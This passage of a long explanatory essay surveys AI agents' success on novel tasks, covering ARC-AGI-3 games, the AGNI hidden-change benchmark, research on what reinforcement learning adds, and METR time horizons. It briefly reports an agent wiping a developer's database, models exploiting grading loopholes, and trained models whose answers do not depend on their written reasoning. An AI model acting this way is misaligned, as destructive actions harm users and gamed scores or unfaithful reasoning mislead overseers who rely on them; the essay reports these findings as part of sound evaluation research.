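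Both models also mistook the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. It inferred the rules of the whole game from a slight visual resemblance and used its moves to test features the game didn't have.

Sometimes a model won a level despite misunderstanding its rules. Opus 4.7 finished the opening level of another game in 37 actions while acting on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The next level required the player to match shapes and push them, and Opus kept using a version of the same assumption until the end. Success at an easy step can reinforce an agent's false assumption, so a first success on an unfamiliar task is a poor guide to whether the agent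 will succeed again.

The two models had somewhat different weaknesses. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory early and act on it firmly, even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, often including the right one, but kept reconsidering them instead of making a plan.

The harness is partly responsible for this. When OpenAI's staff saw similar failures in GPT-5.6 Sol, they traced much of the model's confusion to losing its reasoning after every move. An agent with that limitation would likely identify individual effects but miss how they fit together. The lost reasoning is a less convincing explanation for mistaking a game about keys for Breakout.

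GPT-6 Astra kept track much better. It invented a shorthand for each game. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded a planned series of changes to colored mechanisms. Claude Opus 5 had also turned games into algebraic notation in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In a separate experiment, Astra could write and run its own code. In a maze full of guards, it wrote one program to find a route, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened. Such checks would expose a false theory like Opus 4.7's before the model relied on it in the next level.

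With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Models that understood how a game worked generally played it about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games. The Astra run cost over $300 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game, plus small bonuses.

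### What the games leave out

These results suggest that models can do something useful in a new setting before they have practised there. Astra had never seen the hidden games, and nobody told it how they worked or what their goals were.

A model may still have practised this type of game, since hiding the test games does not stop a developer from training it on similar ones. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to discount it as far as possible. Supporters of broad RL would have little objection to such training, but a sceptic would say that the model had in effect practised the task.

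The results are less informative about pretraining alone. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that as of March 2026, base models answering without extended reasoning still did poorly on the original 2019 ARC puzzles.

The games are also unusually forgiving for a beginner, as the foundation acknowledges. They are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player can often settle a question with one test. Each game has a fixed goal that somebody has already reached. Nothing changes while the player thinks, and a bad move usually wastes only a few actions, which the player may be able to undo. An agent exploring a live database lacks these protections, and may cause damage just by exploring.

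### A familiar job with one thing changed

In AGNI, the agent knows exactly what it is supposed to do, but the usual way of doing it no longer works. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case in which an agent has to save a file in a certain folder. Its method depends on being able to write to that folder, which the instructions don't mention because it is normally true. The researchers make the folder read-only without telling the agent. The agent can still succeed, for example by restoring its write permission, but it first has to find out what is wrong.

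Changes to a computer can easily have no effect on a task or make it impossible. AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection) avoids both problems by starting from successful runs. GPT-5.5 attempts a task several times, and a second copy reads the runs and lists the unstated assumptions behind them. The pipeline then designs a change that makes one of these assumptions false by altering what the agent can see, how it can act, what it has permission to do or how the computer responds. GPT-5.5 then builds the altered environment and writes a solution for it.

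An altered task must pass several checks. Under the original instructions and grading, the new solution must succeed and the old one must fail. GPT-5.5 must also solve the altered task at least once in fresh attempts, without being told about the change. The pipeline reviews those attempts to confirm that the model encountered the change and adapted to it, and rejects the task if the model exploited a loophole in the grading.

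Singh and colleagues then compare pass@1 across three versions of each task. $P_{\text{base}}$ is the rate on the original, $P_{\text{novel}}$ the rate after the hidden change, and $P_{\text{disc}}$ the rate when the instructions disclose the change without saying how to deal with it. From these they define

$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{disc}} = P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{rec}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{disc}}}{\Delta_{\text{adapt}}}$$

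These are the adaptation gap, the disclosure gain and the recovery fraction. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on the original tasks, 60% after a hidden change and 80% once the instructions mention the change. Its adaptation gap is the 30-point drop, its disclosure gain is the 20 points regained, and its recovery fraction is 20/30, or two thirds.

Seven models attempted the original and altered versions of tasks from three collections: Endless Terminals (140 pairs), TB-Lite (118) and Terminal-Bench 2 (87). Each model had five separate runs at each version. The table gives success rates in percent before and after the change.

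| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
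| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |

Every model did worse on every collection after the change, by an average of 30.7, 26.0 and 16.5 points respectively. Scores on the original tasks did not reliably predict how well a model coped with a change. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 before the change and almost 13 points lower after it. A company choosing between the two by their original scores would pick the one more likely to fail when something unexpected happened.

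The gap in percentage points can be misleading, because a model with a low original success rate can't lose many points. On Terminal-Bench 2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 12 points and Mistral-Large-3 lost about 14, but DeepSeek kept 82% of its original success rate and Mistral kept only 33%.

GPT-5.5's results need careful interpretation because it helped make the test. The changes target assumptions it made, which should lower its scores. But the pipeline kept only altered tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once, which should raise them. The changes affected the other models too. Across the three collections, agents encountered the altered part in 90.7% to 99.0% of runs and very rarely succeeded by working around it.

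### Noticing a change and acting on it

Every model did better on Endless Terminals when the instructions disclosed the change. On average, the models recovered 71.7% of their lost performance, with a range from 59.2% to 82.1%. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change, and the rest came from failing at the altered task even when told about the change.

To check whether the agents had failed to notice that anything was wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label each turn by how far the agent had got.

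| Share of runs that reached each stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized that something had changed | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 noticed the change equally often, but GPT-5.5 almost always went on to find the cause and change its approach, while Grok-4.20 often did neither. Models that adapted poorly tended to repeat an approach that had already failed. They took less than one extra turn on average when a task had changed, compared with 1.4 to 2.2 for the models that adapted better. Telling an agent about the change can therefore help even if it would have noticed anyway, because the agent also learns the cause and can choose a suitable method from the start.

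More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5% of the altered tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 61.9% at its highest. But Kimi-2.6 did best at a medium setting and slightly worse at the highest.

### Training agents to expect changes

Singh and colleagues also tried to teach the skill to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They began with ordinary RL on 8,000 terminal tasks, using GRPO, which compares runs within a group and which DeepSeek used to train R1. They then replaced half of those tasks with altered ones. In an "unpaired" set, none of the altered tasks was a version of an ordinary task in the set. In a "paired" set, each task appeared in both its original and its altered form. All the training sets were the same size, and none included any of the test tasks.

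| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Altered as a share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| Half altered, unpaired | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
| Half altered, paired | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |
| Paired, with a stated purpose for each action | 64.3% | 37.9% | 59% |

Ordinary practice made the model much better at terminal work, but it still kept only a fifth of its success when something changed. Training on altered tasks raised that share to about half, at almost no cost to its ordinary performance. (A different training method, ECHO, reached 68.7% and 26.3% on ordinary tasks alone, so the choice of method matters as well.)

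For the last row of the table, the model had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. The reward still depended only on whether the task succeeded. Adding rewards for particular patterns of labels helped very little, and one of these rewards cut success on altered tasks to 25.1%. The added rewards changed which labels the model used far more than they improved its work.

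These experiments support the view that adaptation needs its own training. Training on thousands of varied tasks was not enough when the usual assumptions held in all of them. The model improved most when some training tasks penalized relying on those assumptions. But the same pipeline produced the changes for training and testing, so the results do not show that the model can adapt to very different kinds of change. On TB-Lite, paired training raised success on altered tasks only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

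### Told nothing, or misled by habit

The two results come from different models, which partly explains why AI can master a game with no instructions but have trouble with a folder it can't write to. Singh and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or any other model from the top of the ARC-AGI-3 table, so we can't tell from their figures how large an adaptation gap the newest models have.

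GPT-5.5 was tested on both, and its results show the reverse order. It solved between 71.7% and 79.7% of the altered terminal tasks but scored 0.43% on the games. The two scores measure different things, since the games penalize wasted moves and the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning. Still, they fit the common-sense expectation that a familiar job with one change is easier than a game in which everything is unknown.

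The tests also differ in how much reason an agent has to explore. A player in ARC-AGI-3 has every reason to, because it has no established method to give up. An agent in AGNI has a method that almost always works, so it needs some reason to doubt that method.

The Bayesian account of in-context learning shows why this takes time. Suppose an agent gives a hidden change a prior probability of 1%, and each new sign of trouble is ten times as likely if something has changed. After one sign, the probability of a change is only about 9%. A typing error or a passing fault is still the better guess, so the agent is right to try again once. After two independent signs the probability is about 50%, and after three it is about 91%. But running the same command a third time adds little evidence, because a mistyped command will keep failing too. Checking the folder's permissions would give the agent much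 more evidence. Disclosing the change raises the probability to 100% before the agent starts.

The earlier models' failures on ARC-AGI-3 show that habit can mislead an agent even when a task has no familiar method. GPT-5.5, for example, mistook a game for Breakout when there was no reason to expect Breakout. On both tests, the stronger agents check their assumptions against what happens and drop the ones that fail.

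The easiest remedy is for developers to tell the agent what is different about the system it will work on, but this only helps with differences that somebody knows about. In the terminal tasks, a false assumption usually produces a sign of trouble while the agent can still change course. The agent that wiped the developer's database in July 2026 got no such sign, because its command ran without error on the wrong address.

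## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

Testing the same model before and after RL is the most direct way to find out where its skill at first attempts comes from. In AGNI's training experiments, ordinary RL made a small model much better at terminal work, but a hidden change still reduced its success by four fifths. Researchers have run many similar comparisons in mathematics and programming, but disagree about what the results mean. Some think RL teaches models to solve problems they couldn't solve before, while others think it mostly makes models more likely to produce solutions they could already produce occasionally.

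### How base models catch up

The case that RL adds little new ability rests mainly on an experiment in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). For mathematics, the paper compares base versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) with versions trained by RL on problems with automatically checked answers. The six test sets range from simple word problems to AIME, a hard competition for American high-school students. No model saw worked examples. The paper also compares models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures.

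With one try per problem, the RL versions did better. But the base models gained more from extra tries and overtook them at tens or hundreds of tries per problem. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 tries. Other RL models were nearly 30 points ahead on AIME with one try, but their base models still passed them eventually. Results were similar on programming problems and problems with images.

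Yue and colleagues also followed a model through RL training. Its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell. RL increased both the number of problems a model almost always solved and the number it never solved. For two AIME problems, they found that the base model was also quite likely to write the RL model's solutions. They concluded that RL makes a model favor some of the solutions it could already produce and lose others.

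### What concentration is worth on one try

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems once in a hundred tries. After RL, it solves six of them half the time and never solves the other four.

| Tries allowed | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | 60% |
| 100 | 63% | 60% |
| 256 | 92% | 60% |

An agent that can act only once is 30 times as likely to succeed after RL. The base model overtakes the RL-trained model at the 92nd try. Measured by pass@256, RL does serious damage, because the model can no longer solve four of the problems, but losing those four lowers its one-try average by just 0.4 points.

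Yue and colleagues' tests had an answer key to pick out the one correct solution in a hundred. An agent that can act only once has no such key. It could draft a hundred answers before acting and choose the most common one, but it would then reject a correct answer that appeared only once if any wrong answer appeared twice.

For a first attempt, raising the chance of success from 1% to 50% is most of what matters, even though people who think pretraining is enough can fairly say that the model had the ability before RL. Whether RL can create new abilities matters more for how far it can improve a model. If RL can only make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, the model will never become good at a task that pretraining left completely out of reach.

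### Lucky answers

Every answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would therefore hit the right answer to a given problem about 64% of the time in 1,024 tries. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that base models catch up partly through this kind of luck. (A language model's wrong reasoning is not random, but it can still end in the right number.)

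One study introduced a stricter measure, which counts a try only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Another language model graded the reasoning several times, and the researchers checked some of its grades by hand. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by RL scored well above its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, even at 1,024 tries. The 2025 result is the stronger evidence because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on two easier test sets, where the base model needed few tries to find a correctly reasoned solution.

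Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky answers by reading the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved in one set of word problems. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and for five of six on the hardest AIME problems. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by accident. So lucky answers explain some of the catching up, particularly on AIME, but probably not all of it.

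Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for correct answers alone can improve reasoning. Let $p$ be the chance that the model reasons soundly, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that faulty reasoning does. With large groups of tries, the average advantage $A$ approaches

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{faulty}] = \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

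where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $p$ is 0.2, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the average reward is 0.26. Sound reasoning earns 0.64 more than that and faulty reasoning 0.16 less, so training favors sound reasoning even though nobody grades it.

The pressure is indirect, and it works only while $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of its responses still contained faulty reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short and measuring how much the prediction changes. It concludes that rewarding answers is not enough to make them depend on the reasoning. This is a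 problem for anyone who hopes to decide whether to approve a one-shot action by reading the agent's stated reasons.

### Problems the base model never solves

RL needs at least one success to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a group of eight tries will contain a success about 7.7% of the time, which is enough for the model to learn from. If it succeeds once in 10,000 tries, only about one group in 1,250 will contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the rest.

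One reply is that most experiments stopped too soon. ProRL, a 2025 paper on prolonged RL, suggested that earlier studies had often kept to a single subject and ended training before the model had begun to explore. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL method produced new patterns of reasoning, though the paper also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Wen and colleagues also cite AceReason-Nemotron, which raised pass@k for values of $k$ up to 1,024 and kept its advantage on a programming test where guessing is difficult. These results count against a fixed ceiling, but they do not show that long training always raises it.

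Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a less resource-intensive way past the all-failure groups. They gave a model 256 tries at each problem to find the ones it could barely solve or just failed to solve. They then trained it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of these before starting ordinary RL, and ran the whole cycle three times. Across five small models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by half a point. Pass@1 also improved in every case.

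The new ability in this experiment seems to have come from the worked solutions, with RL making it dependable. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised scores however many tries the model was given. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reports the same limit on RL in agents. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, even after extensive RL, and it began to improve only after the researchers had trained it on expert demonstrations.

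A study of an agent that uses tools found the reverse of Yue and colleagues' pattern. RL helped when the agent had many tries but not when it had only one. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model a search tool and questions that needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 tries, the model solved 77 of 100 questions before RL and 81 after it, gaining five and losing one. With one try, its success rate fell slightly, from 36.3% to 33.5%.

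Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do, but five questions is a small sample, and 64 failed tries do not establish that a model cannot solve a question. A model with a 1% chance of solving a question on each try would fail all 64 about 53% of the time. Their analysis also suggests that RL shifted the agent towards strategies the base model already had. The results show most clearly that RL does not always improve first attempts, even when the training questions are very similar.

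### Whether practice carries over

The main question for novel tasks is whether RL on other tasks helps. Chu and colleagues' *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example solutions. Models trained on an arithmetic card game called GeneralPoints or on a street-navigation task, then faced versions with different rules or a different appearance. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings might count as 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10 each. Models trained by RL carried their skill over to the changed versions, while those trained by SFT tended to apply the old rules. SFT was still useful before RL because it taught the model to answer in a consistent format that RL could score.

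The choice of training examples may explain part of this gap. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to close it by filtering the SFT data, and notes that small models trained on a stronger model's solutions can match or beat those trained with RL in some settings. In any case, a card game with new values for three cards is only slightly novel.

Liu and colleagues tested transfer between much less similar environments. They trained the Llama model by RL on one environment at a time, then gave it one try at each task in the others.

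| Trained by RL on | Household chores (ALFWorld) | Online shopping (WebShop) | Box-pushing (Sokoban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.8% | 34.4% | 12.5% |
| ALFWorld | 73.0% | 15.2% | 14.0% |
| WebShop | 10.8% | 58.0% | 12.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.5% | 15.0% | 48.5% |

Each agent improved greatly at the task it was trained on. Of the six results on other tasks, four were worse than before and two barely changed. The starting model's shopping score came from a short course of RL on WebShop, so the losses on shopping partly reflect forgetting of that earlier training. Training on shopping also cut success at household chores by more than half, which such forgetting does not explain.

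Liu and colleagues reduced the damage by adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw in training. This raised the shopping agent's success at chores from 10.8% to 17.8%, still below its starting level. Letting the model reason step by step during training also helped preserve its other skills. Greater realism did not always help, since training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, did less harm to other skills than training on the more realistic ALFWorld.

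RL on one kind of task can also have no effect on others. Zhai and colleagues' search agent, given 64 tries at each of 100 mathematics problems, solved 84 both before and after RL. Wen and colleagues found no improvement on the Minerva benchmark in a model whose RL had covered only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

These results all come from narrow RL, and supporters of broad RL would not expect one environment to teach a general skill. They would point to AdA, which improved as its pool of training tasks grew. A large language model trained on many kinds of work at once would be a better test.

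### A model denied some of its practice

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026, comes close to such a test. Moonshot made it by giving its earlier model K3 far more training, including RL across "hundreds of downstream domains", according to the announcement on the Kimi website. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed the model's hacking ability rising steadily as this training grew, and traced the rise to security tasks in the RL mix and security material in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL.

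*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights and did not want them to make attackers more capable. It therefore removed the security material from both training stages and kept the general coding tasks. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of tasks and the released model solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The earlier K3 model had solved 33.3%.

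The released model kept about 48 of the 57 points that K3 could have gained, without the practice most relevant to the test. Most of the improvement must have come from other training, probably general coding. Withholding the relevant practice still doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%.

The comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from RL, because Moonshot cut material from both mid-training and RL, and K3.1 Pro had more training of other kinds than K3. Hacking was also not new to the model. K3 could already do a third of the tasks, and the model kept anything it had learned about security in pretraining. General coding also involves finding and understanding bugs, so even the released model had practised much of what the test required.

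Maier notes that a task counted as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts, so the scores also don't measure first-attempt success. If the attempts were independent, the first-attempt success rate (pass@1) could be anywhere from about 43% to 81% for the released model and from about 54% to 90.5% for the other version, depending on how each version's successes were spread over the tasks. The ranges overlap, so the effect of the missing practice on first attempts could be larger or smaller than 9.5 points.

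### Where the skill comes from

Pretraining gives a model much more ability than it can use reliably on its first try. Yue and colleagues found that the base model's pass@256 exceeded the RL models' pass@1 by more than 40 points with each of six RL algorithms. These experiments used fairly small models, and larger ones may need less help from RL.

RL on the task itself, or on very similar problems, has the best-documented effect on first tries, though Zhai and colleagues' study is an exception. Twenty steps of RL raised the success rate of Liu and colleagues' model at online shopping from almost zero to 34.4%. But this training does little for a model that never succeeds, and it can make the model worse at other tasks. For an action that can be taken only once, this training is possible only if somebody can build a close enough copy of the situation.

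The evidence for broad RL is promising but less direct. Moonshot's result suggests that practice on a wide range of tasks can replace most of the practice on a particular skill, at least when that skill is close to others the model has practised. A cleaner experiment would exclude one kind of task from every stage of training, vary only the amount of RL on everything else, and score only first attempts at the excluded tasks.

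## Reliability on long and unfamiliar tasks

A household chore in ALFWorld or a board of MineSweeper takes a few minutes. People want to give agents work that can take days, and one mistake may ruin all the work that follows. An agent that usually completes ten minutes of unfamiliar work without a serious error may be unlikely to complete a week of it without one.

The best-known measurements of how well AI performs on longer tasks come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures an agent's ability by its 50% and 80% "time horizons". These are the task lengths, measured by how long human experts take, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed 50% and 80% of the time.

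### How METR works out a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of experience, and times them on the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the suite's 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

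An agent then attempts each task several times, always from the beginning, and a program marks each run as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which METR (2026) sets out in a note on its statistical choices. Slightly rearranged, the curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour if $\beta$ is 1, and about 24 minutes if $\beta$ is 0.6.

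The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand agents could do one each.

The runs are strictly first attempts, and the people METR times are also new to the work. METR compares these people to new hires or freelancers, and thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long the work would take someone who already knew the project. Although most of the tasks are unpublished, they are only mildly novel, because they are familiar kinds of technical work with clear instructions and a result that a program can score.

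### Growth to a working week

GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about four minutes, and GPT-5 had one of about 2 hours 17 minutes. After correcting a statistical mistake in March 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In January, Cotra had guessed that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March considered that guess much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

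METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing an account in The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier ones, since seven months of growth at that rate, from Opus 4.6 in February to Astra's release in September, would turn 12 hours into about 46.

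The models did worse on tasks that required judgment. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This agrees with the Epoch AI test, in which Hong found that no model met the standard for an employee's work. METR had earlier found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by an automatic score.

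The week-long horizon applies to work whose success a program can check, so METR's curve doesn't give the chance that an agent will succeed at a week of open-ended research.

### How firm the numbers are

In January 2026, only 31 of METR's tasks were at least eight hours long, and METR had timed people on five of them (METR, 2026). Cotra notes that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

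Statistical choices also matter. METR tried many alternatives on Opus 4.6, the model then closest to the limit of what its task suite could measure. Several figures below are rounded or calculated from the percentage changes METR reported.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve, corrected in March 2026 | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Same steepness for every model | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 35 minutes |
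| Unpublished tasks only | 7 hours 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Every task under 15 minutes treated as a success | 9 hours | over 2 hours |

Oddly, crediting the model with more successes on easy tasks lowered its 50% horizon by a quarter (last row). The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the estimated success rate on long tasks and lowers the 80% horizon. The 80% horizon also depends on how the model does on hard tasks, because two parameters determine the whole curve. METR (2026) warned in January that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when it improves on long tasks.

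Task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest task lengths in such data are likely to be overestimates. Adjusting for this might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

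Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether longer tasks are always harder. They fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 models and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They point out that difficulty could also level off or rise steeply among longer tasks, which METR's curve would miss, but they don't dispute the exponential growth.

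The dispute about 80% horizons has been sharper. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, which lowers the average success rate. Suppose an agent solves a one-hour task of typical difficulty 80% of the time, an easy one 95% of the time and a hard one 30% of the time. If the three kinds are equally common, its success rate on one-hour tasks is only 68%. The reanalysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argued that METR ignored this variation and overstated 80% horizons about tenfold.

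METR's researchers replied that their curve already reflects the variation, because they fit it to every run on every task of a given length. The reanalysis's author accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong, but did not accept that the method gives the right average. A statistician who works with METR had meanwhile built a similar statistical model, and its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes and the reanalysis's was about five minutes. Part of the difference may come from how each statistical model handled tasks whose lengths were only estimates.

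The growth rate is much more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and uncertain timings, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. By contrast, a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

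### If the risk of failure were constant

A 50% horizon is of little use to someone who wants the job done properly the first time. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert it to other success rates. Suppose an agent that has made no fatal mistake so far always has the same chance of making one in the next minute of work, measured in human time. The risk per unit of time is the hazard, $\lambda$, and the chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is

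$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/h}, \qquad t_p = h \log_2(1/p)$$

where $h$ is again the 50% horizon and $t_p$ is the longest task the agent finishes with probability $p$. Success decays like a radioactive substance with a half-life of $h$. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that finishes half of its 40-hour tasks would finish a quarter of its 80-hour ones.

| Required chance of success | Longest task for an agent with a 40-hour 50% horizon |
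|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes |

Under this model, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a week of work would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take about half an hour or less.

Under the same model, regular checking could make the agent more reliable. If the harness required the agent to test its work regularly, and the tests caught 90% of fatal mistakes in time to repair them, the hazard would fall to a tenth of its current value. Every horizon in the table would then be ten times longer, and the agent could take on almost six hours of work with 99% reliability. The gain would be smaller if the tests missed more mistakes or if fewer of them could be repaired.

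We can test whether the hazard is constant by comparing METR's 50% and 80% horizons. If it were, the 80% horizon would always be about 32% of the 50% horizon. The GPT-5 figures come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and predate METR's March 2026 correction.

| Model and analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if hazard were constant | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, before the correction | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
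| Claude Opus 4.6, standard curve | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 2 h 27 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, adjusted, same steepness for every model | 7 h 51 min | 2 h 32 min | 1 h 30 min |

In every row, the constant-hazard model overestimates the task length at which the success rate is 80%, by a factor of 1.7 to 3.3. Adjusting for errors in the task lengths narrows this gap but doesn't close it. The logistic curve's poor fit to short tasks also explains part of the gap.

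METR also fitted a Weibull curve, which includes a constant hazard as a special case:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\eta)^k}$$

The scale $\eta$ sets how long the tasks are. The hazard is constant if $k$ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1. METR's Weibull horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a $k$ of about 0.5, or about 0.66 after the adjustment for errors in task lengths. With a $k$ of 0.5, the hazard four hours into a task is half what it is one hour in.

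### Why agents repeat their failures

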